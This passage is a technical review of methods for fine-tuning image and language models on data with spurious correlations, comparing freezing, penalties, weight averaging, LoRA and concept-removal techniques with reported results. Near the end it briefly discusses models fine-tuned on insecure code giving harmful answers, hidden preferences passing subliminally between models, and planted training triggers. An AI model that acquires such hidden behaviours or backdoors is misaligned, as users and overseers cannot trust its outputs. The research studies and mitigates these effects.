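Ye and colleagues propose an algorithm, Freeze then Train, to decide which weights to freeze while training on the biased data itself, a question the work above leaves open. The algorithm is based on their finding that ERM learns the core feature poorly when that feature is noisier than the spurious one.

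1. Run the training images through the pretrained extractor and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the features vary most. Keep a fraction $p$ of the total number of features. With $p = 0.25$ and a ResNet-50, that is 512 of 2,048.
2. Freeze these features, together with the copy of the extractor that produces them.
3. Take a second copy of the pretrained extractor and give it the remaining 1,536 outputs. Train this copy and a head on both sets of features, using ERM on the biased data.
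4. Refit the head on held-out data, as in DFR.

PCA does not use the labels, so wrong labels cannot affect which features it keeps. The shortcut can still affect which ones it keeps, because the pairing of birds and backgrounds in the training images changes how the features vary together. In the linear model, Ye and colleagues prove that the error after refitting approaches the optimum at almost any combination of noise levels. The proof requires the core signal to lie within the leading principal directions and $p$ to be large enough to cover them. The signal from a small bird in front of a varied landscape might not lie within those directions.

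They tested the method on Waterbirds with flipped labels. The columns for $p=0$ and $p=1$ correspond to plain ERM and to frozen pretrained features alone:

| Core noise | $p=0$ (%) | $p=0.25$ (%) | $p=0.5$ (%) | $p=1$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 93.2 |
| 2% | 93.6 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| 4% | 92.8 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 92.6 |
| 6% | 90.8 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| 8% | 88.5 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
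| 10% | 87.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 93.1 |

At $p=0.25$, the combination's gain over ERM grows from nothing at 2% noise to 4.8 points at 10%. When the noise is high, the frozen features alone do just as well, so the supervised half adds nothing. Combining the two can still help when the noise level is unknown, as it usually is in practice, because the combination stays within half a point of ERM on clean labels and roughly matches the frozen features on noisy ones.

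Freeze then Train also resembles the joined-features test for hidden losses, except that the second copy learns alongside the frozen features and has fewer outputs than a full extractor. Adding the pretrained features brought no gain when the labels were clean, so fine-tuning had apparently discarded little that a linear head could use. With 10% label noise, adding them gained several points, so fine-tuning had apparently discarded more of these usable features.

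The accuracies come from two groups defined by background, which can hide serious failures. CVaR-DRO, a rival method that gives extra weight to examples with a high loss, scored exactly 77.8% at 6%, 8% and 10% noise, both on average and in the worst group. Landbirds make up 77.8% of the standard test set, so the model was almost certainly predicting "landbird" every time. Its worst-group accuracy over the usual four groups would be zero. Mislabelled pictures had probably received much of the extra weight, as can happen with automatic feature reweighting.

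On CelebA, Freeze then Train gained only 0.7 points at 10% noise. On Dominoes, it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 78.1%, averaged over 25 noise settings. It also helped with general shifts. When Ye and colleagues trained on three visual domains and refitted the head on a fourth, average gains over ERM ranged from 2.3 to 2.8 points across three datasets. Average accuracy on clean Waterbirds was only 0.4 points below ERM's, but the finished model contains two extractors, so each prediction takes about twice the computation.

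### A penalty on distance

A softer limit lets every weight move but charges for the distance. With $B_0$ as the pretrained extractor, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\lVert B-B_0\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price. The new head has no pretrained value to stay near, so it is usually left out of the penalty.

In the earlier linear regression, where $c$ and $s$ agree 95% of the time, a penalty of 0.1 times the squared distance from the starting weights has little influence along the direction where the two features agree. Along the direction where they differ, it stops the weights halfway between the start and the correct answer, whether the start is good or bad. A model that starts at $0.8c+0.2s$ ends at $0.9c+0.1s$, and minority examples score 0.8. A model that starts with $s$ alone ends at $0.5c+0.5s$, and minority examples score 0.

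Lee and colleagues tried penalizing the sum of the absolute weight changes, which worked better for them than penalizing squared changes. The penalty made no real difference on Waterbirds (87.6%, against 88.0% for unrestricted fine-tuning on the same balanced images) or CelebA (82.6% against 82.2%). On the five other tasks, it helped with some and hurt with others. Because it kept the weights near those of the biased model rather than the ImageNet weights, these results are little evidence of whether staying near the ImageNet weights would protect minority groups during training on biased data.

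### Smaller learning rates for lower layers

Lower layers detect general properties such as edges and textures, and a common precaution is to train them more slowly than the head. In the earlier example with one feature, where $c$ and $s$ always agree and the head starts at zero, one can work out the effect exactly. If the extractor's learning rate is $\varepsilon$ times the head's, the conserved quantity becomes $v^2-(p^2+1)/(2\varepsilon)$, and training ends when

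$$p^2(p^2-1)=2\varepsilon.$$

Equal learning rates give the earlier minority score of 0.707. Reducing the extractor's rate tenfold raises the score to 0.924, and as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero the result approaches that of linear probing. The lower rate helps here only because the pretrained feature is pure $c$. If the extractor also outputs $s$, the head learns the shortcut when the extractor changes slowly, as it would in linear probing.

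Lee and colleagues set the learning rates automatically. For each tensor of weights $\theta$ with gradient $g$, they compute $\lVert g\rVert_2/\lVert\theta\rVert_2$, rescale these ratios to lie between 0 and 1, and multiply the base learning rate by them. Layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights then change the most, wherever they are in the network. This improved on full fine-tuning by 0.5 to 1.8 points on the image corruptions, the new subtypes and the reversed labels, but by 0.0 points on Waterbirds and CelebA.

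Unfreezing the layers gradually, from last to first, gave 78.5% on CelebA, nearly 4 points below training all the layers at once, even though the last layer was the right place to start.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2022, known as WiSE-FT, that needs no change to the training run. One fine-tunes all the weights, then averages the result $\theta_1$ with the pretrained weights $\theta_0$:

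$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The average is a single network, so prediction takes no more compute than before, but the pretrained model needs a head for the new task. CLIP can build one from the class names, while a ResNet-50 would need a linear probe.

In the one-feature example, the probed model gives minority examples a score of 1, and the model fine-tuned from a zero head gives them 0.707. Averaging the two models' weights equally gives 0.854. But in the run whose head started at $-1$, the fine-tuned head also ended at $-1$, and averaging it with the probe's head of $+1$ produces a head of zero, which gives every example a score of 0. The method depends on the two networks having their features arranged in the same way, which is more likely when fine-tuning starts from the probe's head.

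Worst-group results for weight averaging are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns other methods that keep a fine-tuned CLIP close to the original. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet in several ways and then tested it on Waterbirds without any Waterbirds training, using only the class names:

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Four shifted ImageNet test sets, average (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) |
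|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 59.5 | 25.9 |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 27.1 |
| FLYP, which keeps CLIP's original training objective | 82.6 | 60.6 | 21.5 |
| CAR-FT, which preserves CLIP's response to context | 81.9 | 62.5 | 24.8 |
| CaRot, which stays near a running average of the model | 83.1 | 63.7 | 27.1 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 | 40.2 |

The ImageNet columns are for the smaller of the two CLIP models in the study. CaRot beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.6 points on the shifted ImageNet sets but only matched it on the worst group of Waterbirds. FLYP and CAR-FT did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted sets but worse on Waterbirds. None of these methods reduced ordinary accuracy.

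StarFT did better on Waterbirds because it targets backgrounds explicitly. Kim and colleagues add phrases such as "in the desert" to the class descriptions and penalise the model if its response to these altered descriptions differs from the original CLIP's. Its 40.2% is still poor compared with models trained on Waterbirds. The experiment also has no strongly biased training set, so it shows how much background reliance ImageNet fine-tuning adds or removes, not how the methods would perform when trained on data with a 95% correlation.

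### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the form of the update rather than its size. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a product of two thin matrices to add to it:

$$W' = W + PQ,$$

where $P$ has only $r$ columns and $Q$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights and a rank $r$ of 16, the update has 24,576 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. Practitioners use LoRA mainly to save memory, but it also seems a natural way to protect pretrained features. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a workshop abstract on general distribution shift, argues that training selected parts of a model preserves pretrained information.

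A low-rank update may easily capture a shortcut, though. In Kumar and colleagues' linear network, the gradient for the extractor is the outer product of the head vector and a weighted sum of the training inputs. That matrix has rank 1, so even a rank-1 limit on the update allows the first step towards distortion.

*Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* (2025) reports that rank-16 LoRA on a ViT-B/16 vision transformer reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.5% on Waterbirds and 40.0% on CelebA, with average accuracies of 90.4% and 96.1%. In the studies described earlier, full fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 gave worst-group accuracies of 68.9% to 74.9% on Waterbirds and 44.0% to 46.9% on CelebA. The networks differ too much for a close comparison, but LoRA still left worst-group accuracy well below average accuracy on both datasets. The paper does compare the two methods on the same network for six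 ordinary image tasks, where LoRA averaged 87.4% and full fine-tuning 89.4%.

The paper's own variant is designed to separate task-relevant information from other information inside the low-rank update. It raised worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.3 on CelebA. Both gains were smaller than the variation between its runs.

*FiLoRA* (2026) tests both LoRA and full fine-tuning by removing the shortcut from the input and checking whether the prediction changes. Models trained with either method gave substantially unstable predictions, which suggests that they had come to depend on the shortcut. No published study appears to compare worst-group accuracy for full fine-tuning, partial freezing and LoRA on one network with equal tuning.

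Hyperparameter tuning could easily decide such a comparison. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on a classifier for unsafe prompts, with 15 runs of each. Choosing new learning rates on validation data raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered full fine-tuning's by 0.6, leaving both at about 84%. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) instead gives both methods the same set of learning rates, because large steps can make features drift with any method.

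A low rank may even make matters worse. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies how a hidden preference, such as a favourite animal, passes from one language model to another through training data. With the learning rate tuned at each rank, the preference transferred more strongly under LoRA than under full fine-tuning, and the transfer weakened steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256. A hidden preference differs from a background correlated with a label, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to test LoRA on minority groups.

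### Changing the features on purpose

All the limits above are meant to preserve the pretrained features. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* instead changes them deliberately, using a method called SCER that requires a group label for each training image. SCER computes the average feature vector of every group. The differences between backgrounds within a class, averaged over the classes, give a spurious direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$. The differences between classes on the same background give a core direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$.

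For a class with head weights $\beta$, and with $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the features, the reliance on a direction $\Delta$ comes to

$$R(\Delta)=\frac{\beta^{\top}\Delta}{\sqrt{\beta^{\top}\Sigma\beta}}.$$

This is roughly the change in the class score when an input moves by $\Delta$, measured in standard deviations of that score. (It is only roughly so because the paper takes the absolute value of each coordinate of the differences.) SCER averages $R$ over the classes and adds it to a loss on the worst group:

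$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}+\lambda_{\text{spur}}R(\Delta_{\text{spur}})-\lambda_{\text{core}}R(\Delta_{\text{core}}).$$

This choice is based on a theorem that, in the usual case, the worst-group error is $\Phi\big(\tfrac12R(\Delta_{\text{spur}})-\tfrac12R(\Delta_{\text{core}})\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the core reliance is 3 and the spurious reliance is 1, the error is 16%. If the spurious reliance falls to zero, the error falls to 7%.

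With a ResNet-50, SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. These results are less than a percentage point above the 90.7% and 90.6% that Izmailov and colleagues got from group DRO with early stopping. The improvement looks larger in the SCER paper, which lists group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds. SCER had a bigger advantage on coloured digits with a 99% correlation, where it scored 56.0% and the next best method scored 47.5%. When one group was missing from the training data, SCER scored 59.6% and group DRO scored 44.1%.

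Average accuracy was lower than with ERM, by 2.4 points on CelebA and 3.7 on CivilComments. SCER can also work with groups that another algorithm guesses, but the paper tests this only on coloured digits, where the guesses matched the true groups more than 95% of the time.

It is less certain that the gains come from better features. The penalty contains the head weights $\beta$, so training can lower it by changing the head alone. But a two-dimensional map of the Waterbirds features shows images grouped by bird rather than background, which suggests that the extractor changed too. A stronger test would be to fit a new head to the biased data, as was done with group DRO, whose extractor offered almost no protection.

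### Which method fits which data

For a practitioner, the choice depends less on how much of the network to freeze than on what is known about the groups:

| Available data | Where to start | What to try next | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced held-out examples | Full fine-tuning on the biased data, then a new head (DFR) | A single deeper block, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, if the new head falls short; Freeze then Train if the labels are noisy | The rarest group limits the size of the balanced set |
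| Group labels for the whole training set | Group DRO with early stopping | SCER, especially if a group is extremely rare or missing | Robustness may lie mostly in the head and disappear if someone refits it on biased data |
| A few group labels | A new head on held-out examples, weighted or selected by the first model's mistakes, with the group labels kept for choosing settings | A search for minority examples within the rarest class, to build a small balanced set | Noisy labels look like minority examples |
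| No group labels | A strong pretrained network with a probe on whitened features | LP-FT with a small learning rate; Zhu and colleagues' estimated groups if the network is CLIP | Most published results, including Zhu and colleagues', used group labels to select the final model |

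## Fine-tuning and probing language models on biased data

Most of the evidence so far comes from image models, whose pretrained features often suit the new task before any fine-tuning. Language models' pretrained features can be much less suited to the new task.

### BERT before and after fine-tuning

Izmailov and colleagues repeated their before-and-after measurement on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate and negation words are the shortcut. They fitted a group-balanced head to the features of four pretrained models, fine-tuned all the weights for five epochs, and fitted a new head again. DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT:

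| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Pretrained features, new head | Fine-tuned model as trained | Fine-tuned features, new head | Net change in the features | Loss due to the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4 | 66.1 | 73.8 | +36.4 | 7.7 |
| BERT-Large | 34.4 | 70.6 | 76.6 | +42.2 | 6.0 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5 | 80.4 | 82.3 | +23.8 | 1.9 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8 | 81.2 | 84.8 | +23.0 | 3.6 |

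Unlike on Waterbirds, frozen features are not good enough here. The two BERT models started only slightly above the 33% that random guessing among the three classes would get in every group. A shortage of refitting data probably doesn't explain this, since the smallest validation group has 613 pairs, enough for a balanced set of 3,678. A biased head also lowers worst-group accuracy much less than on Waterbirds, where the drop was about 20 points.

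Despite the low starting scores, pretraining evidently gave BERT a lot of useful information that a linear head could not yet use. A BERT-Base trained on MultiNLI from random weights reached 45.4% with a new head, which is better than the frozen pretrained features but 28 points below the pretrained and fine-tuned ones. The head may have been unable to use the pretrained information because a BERT classifier usually passes it a single vector, taken from the first position in the text. Fine-tuning can teach the network to collect information about both sentences there.

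Fine-tuning also made the shortcut easier to decode. The worst-group accuracy of a head trained to detect negation in BERT-Base rose from 69.9% to 83.6%, so the same run can make both core and spurious features easier to decode.

However, raising weight decay from 0 to 3 lowered BERT-Base's DFR accuracy from 73.8% to 66.0%, while negation became even easier to detect, at 94.4%. With a weight decay of 10, DFR accuracy fell to 39.9%, and nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning was lost. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values, so a strong setting can erase what the model learned in pretraining.

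### When two text features always agree

MultiNLI contains some sentences that break the usual pairing of spurious feature and label. An informal study from August 2026 looked at text classifiers trained without any such examples. In one case, all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. A classifier can separate the two classes by language or by content, and only texts that break the pairing, such as Spanish prose, show which one it has learned.

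The researchers defined 37 features with two values each, ranging from language and capital letters to lying and sycophancy. They could build suitable texts for 663 of the 666 possible pairs of features. For each pair, they trained on both ways of matching the values (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 training sets. One language model wrote most of the passages and another checked their labels. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics so that the topic would not reveal the label.

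They trained three kinds of classifier on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The first was a full fine-tune, in which the model reads a passage and answers with one of two letters. The other two were linear probes on the model without fine-tuning. One used the activations averaged over the passage, and the other used those at the last position of the question, just before the model answers.

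To score a contest between features $A$ and $B$, they took the two kinds of text on which the features disagree and averaged the classifier's log-odds in favour of the label that $A$ suggests. This average, $D(A,B)$, is positive if the classifier follows $A$. They then gave each feature a single number, its strength $s$, chosen so that

$$D(A,B)\approx s_A-s_B$$

fits as well as possible over all pairs. Chess ratings work in much the same way. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 2, the predicted margin would be 7, or odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the label that language suggests.

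To test the score, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time, fitted the strengths to the remaining pairs and predicted which feature would win in the omitted pair. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Language and leetspeak (spelling with numerals in place of letters) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's mention of being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies will therefore often learn something else if another feature, such as an emotional tone, also fits its training labels. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, learned harmfulness much more readily during fine-tuning, but the other safety-related features improved less.

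The training objective made little difference. When one feature was clearly stronger, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, led models to rely on the same features as ordinary fine-tuning did. A shortcut may not always reduce DPO's accuracy much, though. On one instruction-following task in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), its accuracy averaged 40.1% across three Llama models when the spurious correlation was 10% and 37.1% when it was 90%.

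### Why probes and fine-tuning choose differently

For a probe, the winner follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the averaged activations of a passage are

$$m+a\,d_A+b\,d_B,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the values of the two features, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the directions in which the features move the activations. In training $a$ and $b$ always agree, so the difference between the two class averages points along $d_A+d_B$. A strongly regularised probe points roughly the same way. Its score for a passage with $a=1$ and $b=-1$, measured from the midpoint $m$, is then

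$$(d_A+d_B)^{\top}(d_A-d_B)=\lVert d_A\rVert^2-\lVert d_B\rVert^2.$$

The probe relies more on whichever feature changes the activations more. For example, the earlier probe predicted $0.2c+0.8s$ because its background feature was twice as large as its core feature and so had four times the influence.

In the experiments, the size of these movements predicted the strengths well for probes but less well for fine-tuning. For example, a planted word or a random string of characters barely changes the average over a passage, yet fine-tuning can learn to rely on it. The researchers could not establish why, but they suspect that fine-tuning uses attention to find them.

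They describe the strengths under the two methods as only weakly correlated, but the rank correlation was a moderate 0.63 for the probe that averages over the passage. Activation differences at the answer position tracked fine-tuning strengths more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85. In three other language models, probes at that position also reproduced the fine-tuning ranking better (0.86 to 0.89) than passage-averaged probes did (0.65 to 0.71). Much of the disagreement may therefore come from where activations are probed and whether the model has processed the question, rather than from the fact that only one method changes the weights.

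Fine-tuning was also less predictable. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of runs collapsed and gave the same answer to nearly every text. The outcome sometimes depended on how the values were paired. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to distinguish confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. This hardly ever happened with probes.

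### Steering the classifier towards the intended feature

Practitioners usually know which feature should define the label and can name it in the prompt. The researchers added an instruction to classify by a named feature and ignore everything else. In the large majority of cases, this shifted fine-tuned models' classifications towards the named feature, and it usually did so even when a competing feature would otherwise have prevailed. A few of the strongest features had less influence when named. At 27 billion parameters, the instruction worked even when the named feature was lying.

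The instruction barely affected the probes, even though it came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it. Making the weaker feature more extreme also affected fine-tuning much more than probing. When every sentence of a passage was an outrageous lie, or the equivalent for another feature, log-odds shifted by an average of 3.7 for fine-tuning and 0.22 for the probe. The winner changed in only one of the 663 probe contests.

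Examples that break the pairing helped both methods, and the benefit depended on their number rather than their share of the data. This is encouraging for someone with a large dataset and a fixed budget for finding rare cases. The average loss weights each group by its share, so it does not directly explain the result. Perhaps a large model fits the rare examples regardless of their share, but learns a general rule only when there are enough of them to make the rule easier to learn than memorising each one.

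Examples of one minority group can also help with the other. After training on both majority groups and one minority group, the classifier handled the missing minority group correctly in 69% of cases. It regularly failed when the shortcut's strength exceeded that of the intended feature by more than about 12.7, mostly with features such as lying. Including one kind of counterexample is therefore useful even when the other kind is unavailable, but it may not correct the errors on the missing group.

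### Is a probe the safer choice?

A probe leaves the pretrained features intact, but it will rely on the shortcut if the shortcut occupies more of the activation space than the core feature. In the feature-strength experiments, a clearer prompt or more extreme examples did little to change this, though both could redirect a fine-tuned model. The average results of Kumar and colleagues could suggest that a probe is safer than full fine-tuning whenever the deployment data may differ from the training data, but these experiments count against that as a general rule.

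The experiments do not show that fine-tuning is generally safer either, because the data do not determine which feature of a pair is the core one. A classifier that follows language, for example, is right if language is the core feature and wrong if content is. If each feature in a pair is treated as the core one once, any classifier that always follows one of the two is right exactly half the time, whichever method produced it. A fair ranking of the methods would need a list of realistic tasks in which the intended feature is fixed in advance.

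The results also don't show that fine-tuning damaged pretrained features, because a model that answers based on a text's language may still represent the difference between code and prose well. The fine-tuned model and the probe correspond to numbers 1 and 2 in the four-number procedure, with log-odds in place of worst-group accuracy. The study has no counterpart to numbers 3 and 4, because the researchers did not refit a head on balanced texts before or after fine-tuning.

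The findings also need independent confirmation. AI tools carried out most of the experiments, and the main researcher did not review the code in detail. The researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%. The greatest worry is that the generated text may contain regularities that nobody noticed.

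### Naming the shortcut during training

An instruction can also name the shortcut instead of the intended feature. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out at test time. The idea is that a model trained to use the shortcut on request is less likely to use it by default.

In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained to predict sentiment scores from 0 to 4 for restaurant reviews. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0 to 2. The test data reversed this correlation, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. Training with an instruction to score ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the biased data. An instruction about the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, worked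 much less well. Changing only the test prompt made little difference.

Like linear probing before fine-tuning, this method can reduce the training errors at the start of fine-tuning. If the instruction already makes the model predict high scores for ambiance reviews, the errors are smaller, and gradient descent builds less of the shortcut into the weights. Wichers and colleagues found evidence that fits this account. The more strongly an instruction produced the shortcut in the model before training, the better it protected the model afterwards, with a correlation of 0.90 over the instructions they tried in this setting. A practitioner can therefore compare candidate instructions with little compute before fine-tuning.

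However, this approach requires someone to know the shortcut and describe it accurately, and the wording can matter a great deal. In a related experiment on sycophancy, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" at the start of an instruction removed much of its effect. The reported accuracies are also based on the models' answers, so they do not show whether the instruction preserved the core feature or just changed how the models used it.

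### Blocking a concept while the model trains

Casademunt and colleagues proposed a more direct intervention in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning. It first looks for directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. One version takes candidate directions from principal component analysis, and another takes them from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features of which only a few are active at once. Someone then has to decide which candidates are unwanted. For a direction $d$ of length 1, fine-tuning replaces each activation vector $h$ with

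$$h-(d^{\top}h)\,d,$$

so the layers above receive nothing along $d$ and cannot learn to rely on it there. The training data stay the same.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that this can remove too much, since the task itself may need the concept. Their alternative, GRASP, leaves the activations alone and limits the weight updates:

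1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA.
2. For each adapted weight matrix, find the strongest single direction of change, given by an output vector $u$ and an input vector $v$ of length 1.
3. Discard this fine-tune, start again from the pretrained model, and remove the component along $uv^{\top}$ from every gradient.

The second run can still use what the pretrained model already had along that direction but cannot add to it. The method assumes that the shortcut causes the strongest direction of change, so nobody needs to identify the shortcut.

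They compared the methods on a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained to write insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The ideal result is a model that writes the insecure code it was trained to write but otherwise behaves normally:

| Method | Harmful answers to unrelated questions (%) | Insecure code on the trained task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 4.0 | 93.9 |
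| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| GRASP, three epochs | 0.0 | 92.3 |

Concept ablation reduced the side effect but lowered task performance by 7 to 9 points, while GRASP lowered it by less than 2. A second test used financial advice from Reddit, chosen so that 70% of the documents leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while GRASP limited the rise to 0.397. The model's financial answers scored 1.69 out of 5 for substance before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.99 after fine-tuning with GRASP.

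These are tests of unwanted behaviour in generated text, and a classifier with a spurious cue may be harder for GRASP. Its theory gives a lower bound on how well $u$ and $v$ match the true shortcut directions,

$$1-\frac{2\,\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\bar\alpha_S\sqrt{r_T}},$$

apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here $\lVert\mu_T\rVert$ is the size of the average task gradient, $\bar\alpha_S$ the size of the shortcut's gradient, and $r_T$ the number of separate directions over which the task is spread. If the shortcut's gradient is ten times as large as the task's and the task has 25 directions, the bound is 0.96. If the two are equally large and the task has only one direction, it is −1, which guarantees nothing.

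A two-class task can easily resemble the second case. In the earlier example where $c$ and $s$ always agree, every update to the extractor points along their sum, so GRASP would remove that direction and, with it, all the learning about the task. The method is more promising when a varied task has one consistent side effect than when a single core feature competes with a single shortcut.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on misleading prompts

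A safety filter that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe can learn to react to alarming words instead of harmful requests. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* tests for this with harmless prompts that look harmful, alongside truly toxic ones as a control. The comparison uses a matched pair of models with 400 million parameters. The encoder reads the whole prompt at once, and the decoder processes it from left to right and can generate text:

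| Model and training target | Harmless prompts flagged, LoRA (%) | Harmless prompts flagged, full (%) | Toxic prompts flagged, LoRA (%) | Toxic prompts flagged, full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label from a head | 37.9 | 27.1 | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| Decoder, label from a head | 61.7 | 53.3 | 78.4 | 72.4 |
| Decoder, label as a word | 66.0 | 45.7 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| Decoder, label and a reason | 29.1 | 34.2 | 88.4 | 93.0 |

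Full fine-tuning has a clear advantage only in the encoder, where it raised fewer false alarms and caught more toxic prompts. In the decoder rows, the method with fewer false alarms also missed more toxic prompts, so part of each difference may be a shift in the threshold. All these runs used learning rates fixed in advance. Tuning the learning rates closed the encoder's gap on ordinary prompts, so its gap on misleading prompts may also come from the learning rates.

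The training target had a larger effect than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. When the LoRA decoder was also trained to write one sentence explaining its verdict, false alarms fell from 66.0% to 29.1% and it caught more toxic prompts. The sentence must help through training, because the model generates the label first and the sentence cannot influence the verdict at test time. On ordinary test prompts, a sentence of the same length without relevant content brought no gain. A reason may help because it identifies which property of the prompt justifies the label, while "unsafe" alone does not. But some of the improvement could come from the knowledge of the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the reasons, which flagged only 2% to 3% of the harmless prompts without any training on the task.

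The prompts have no labelled spurious feature, so these results are indirect evidence about shortcuts. Planted triggers offer a more controlled case, because an attacker deliberately ties these cues to a label. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025), higher-rank LoRA models were more vulnerable to such triggers but more robust to untargeted corruption of the training data. By contrast, the hidden preferences described earlier transferred more weakly at higher ranks. Practitioners using LoRA should therefore compare several ranks on examples that break the suspected shortcut, tuning the learning rate separately for each rank.
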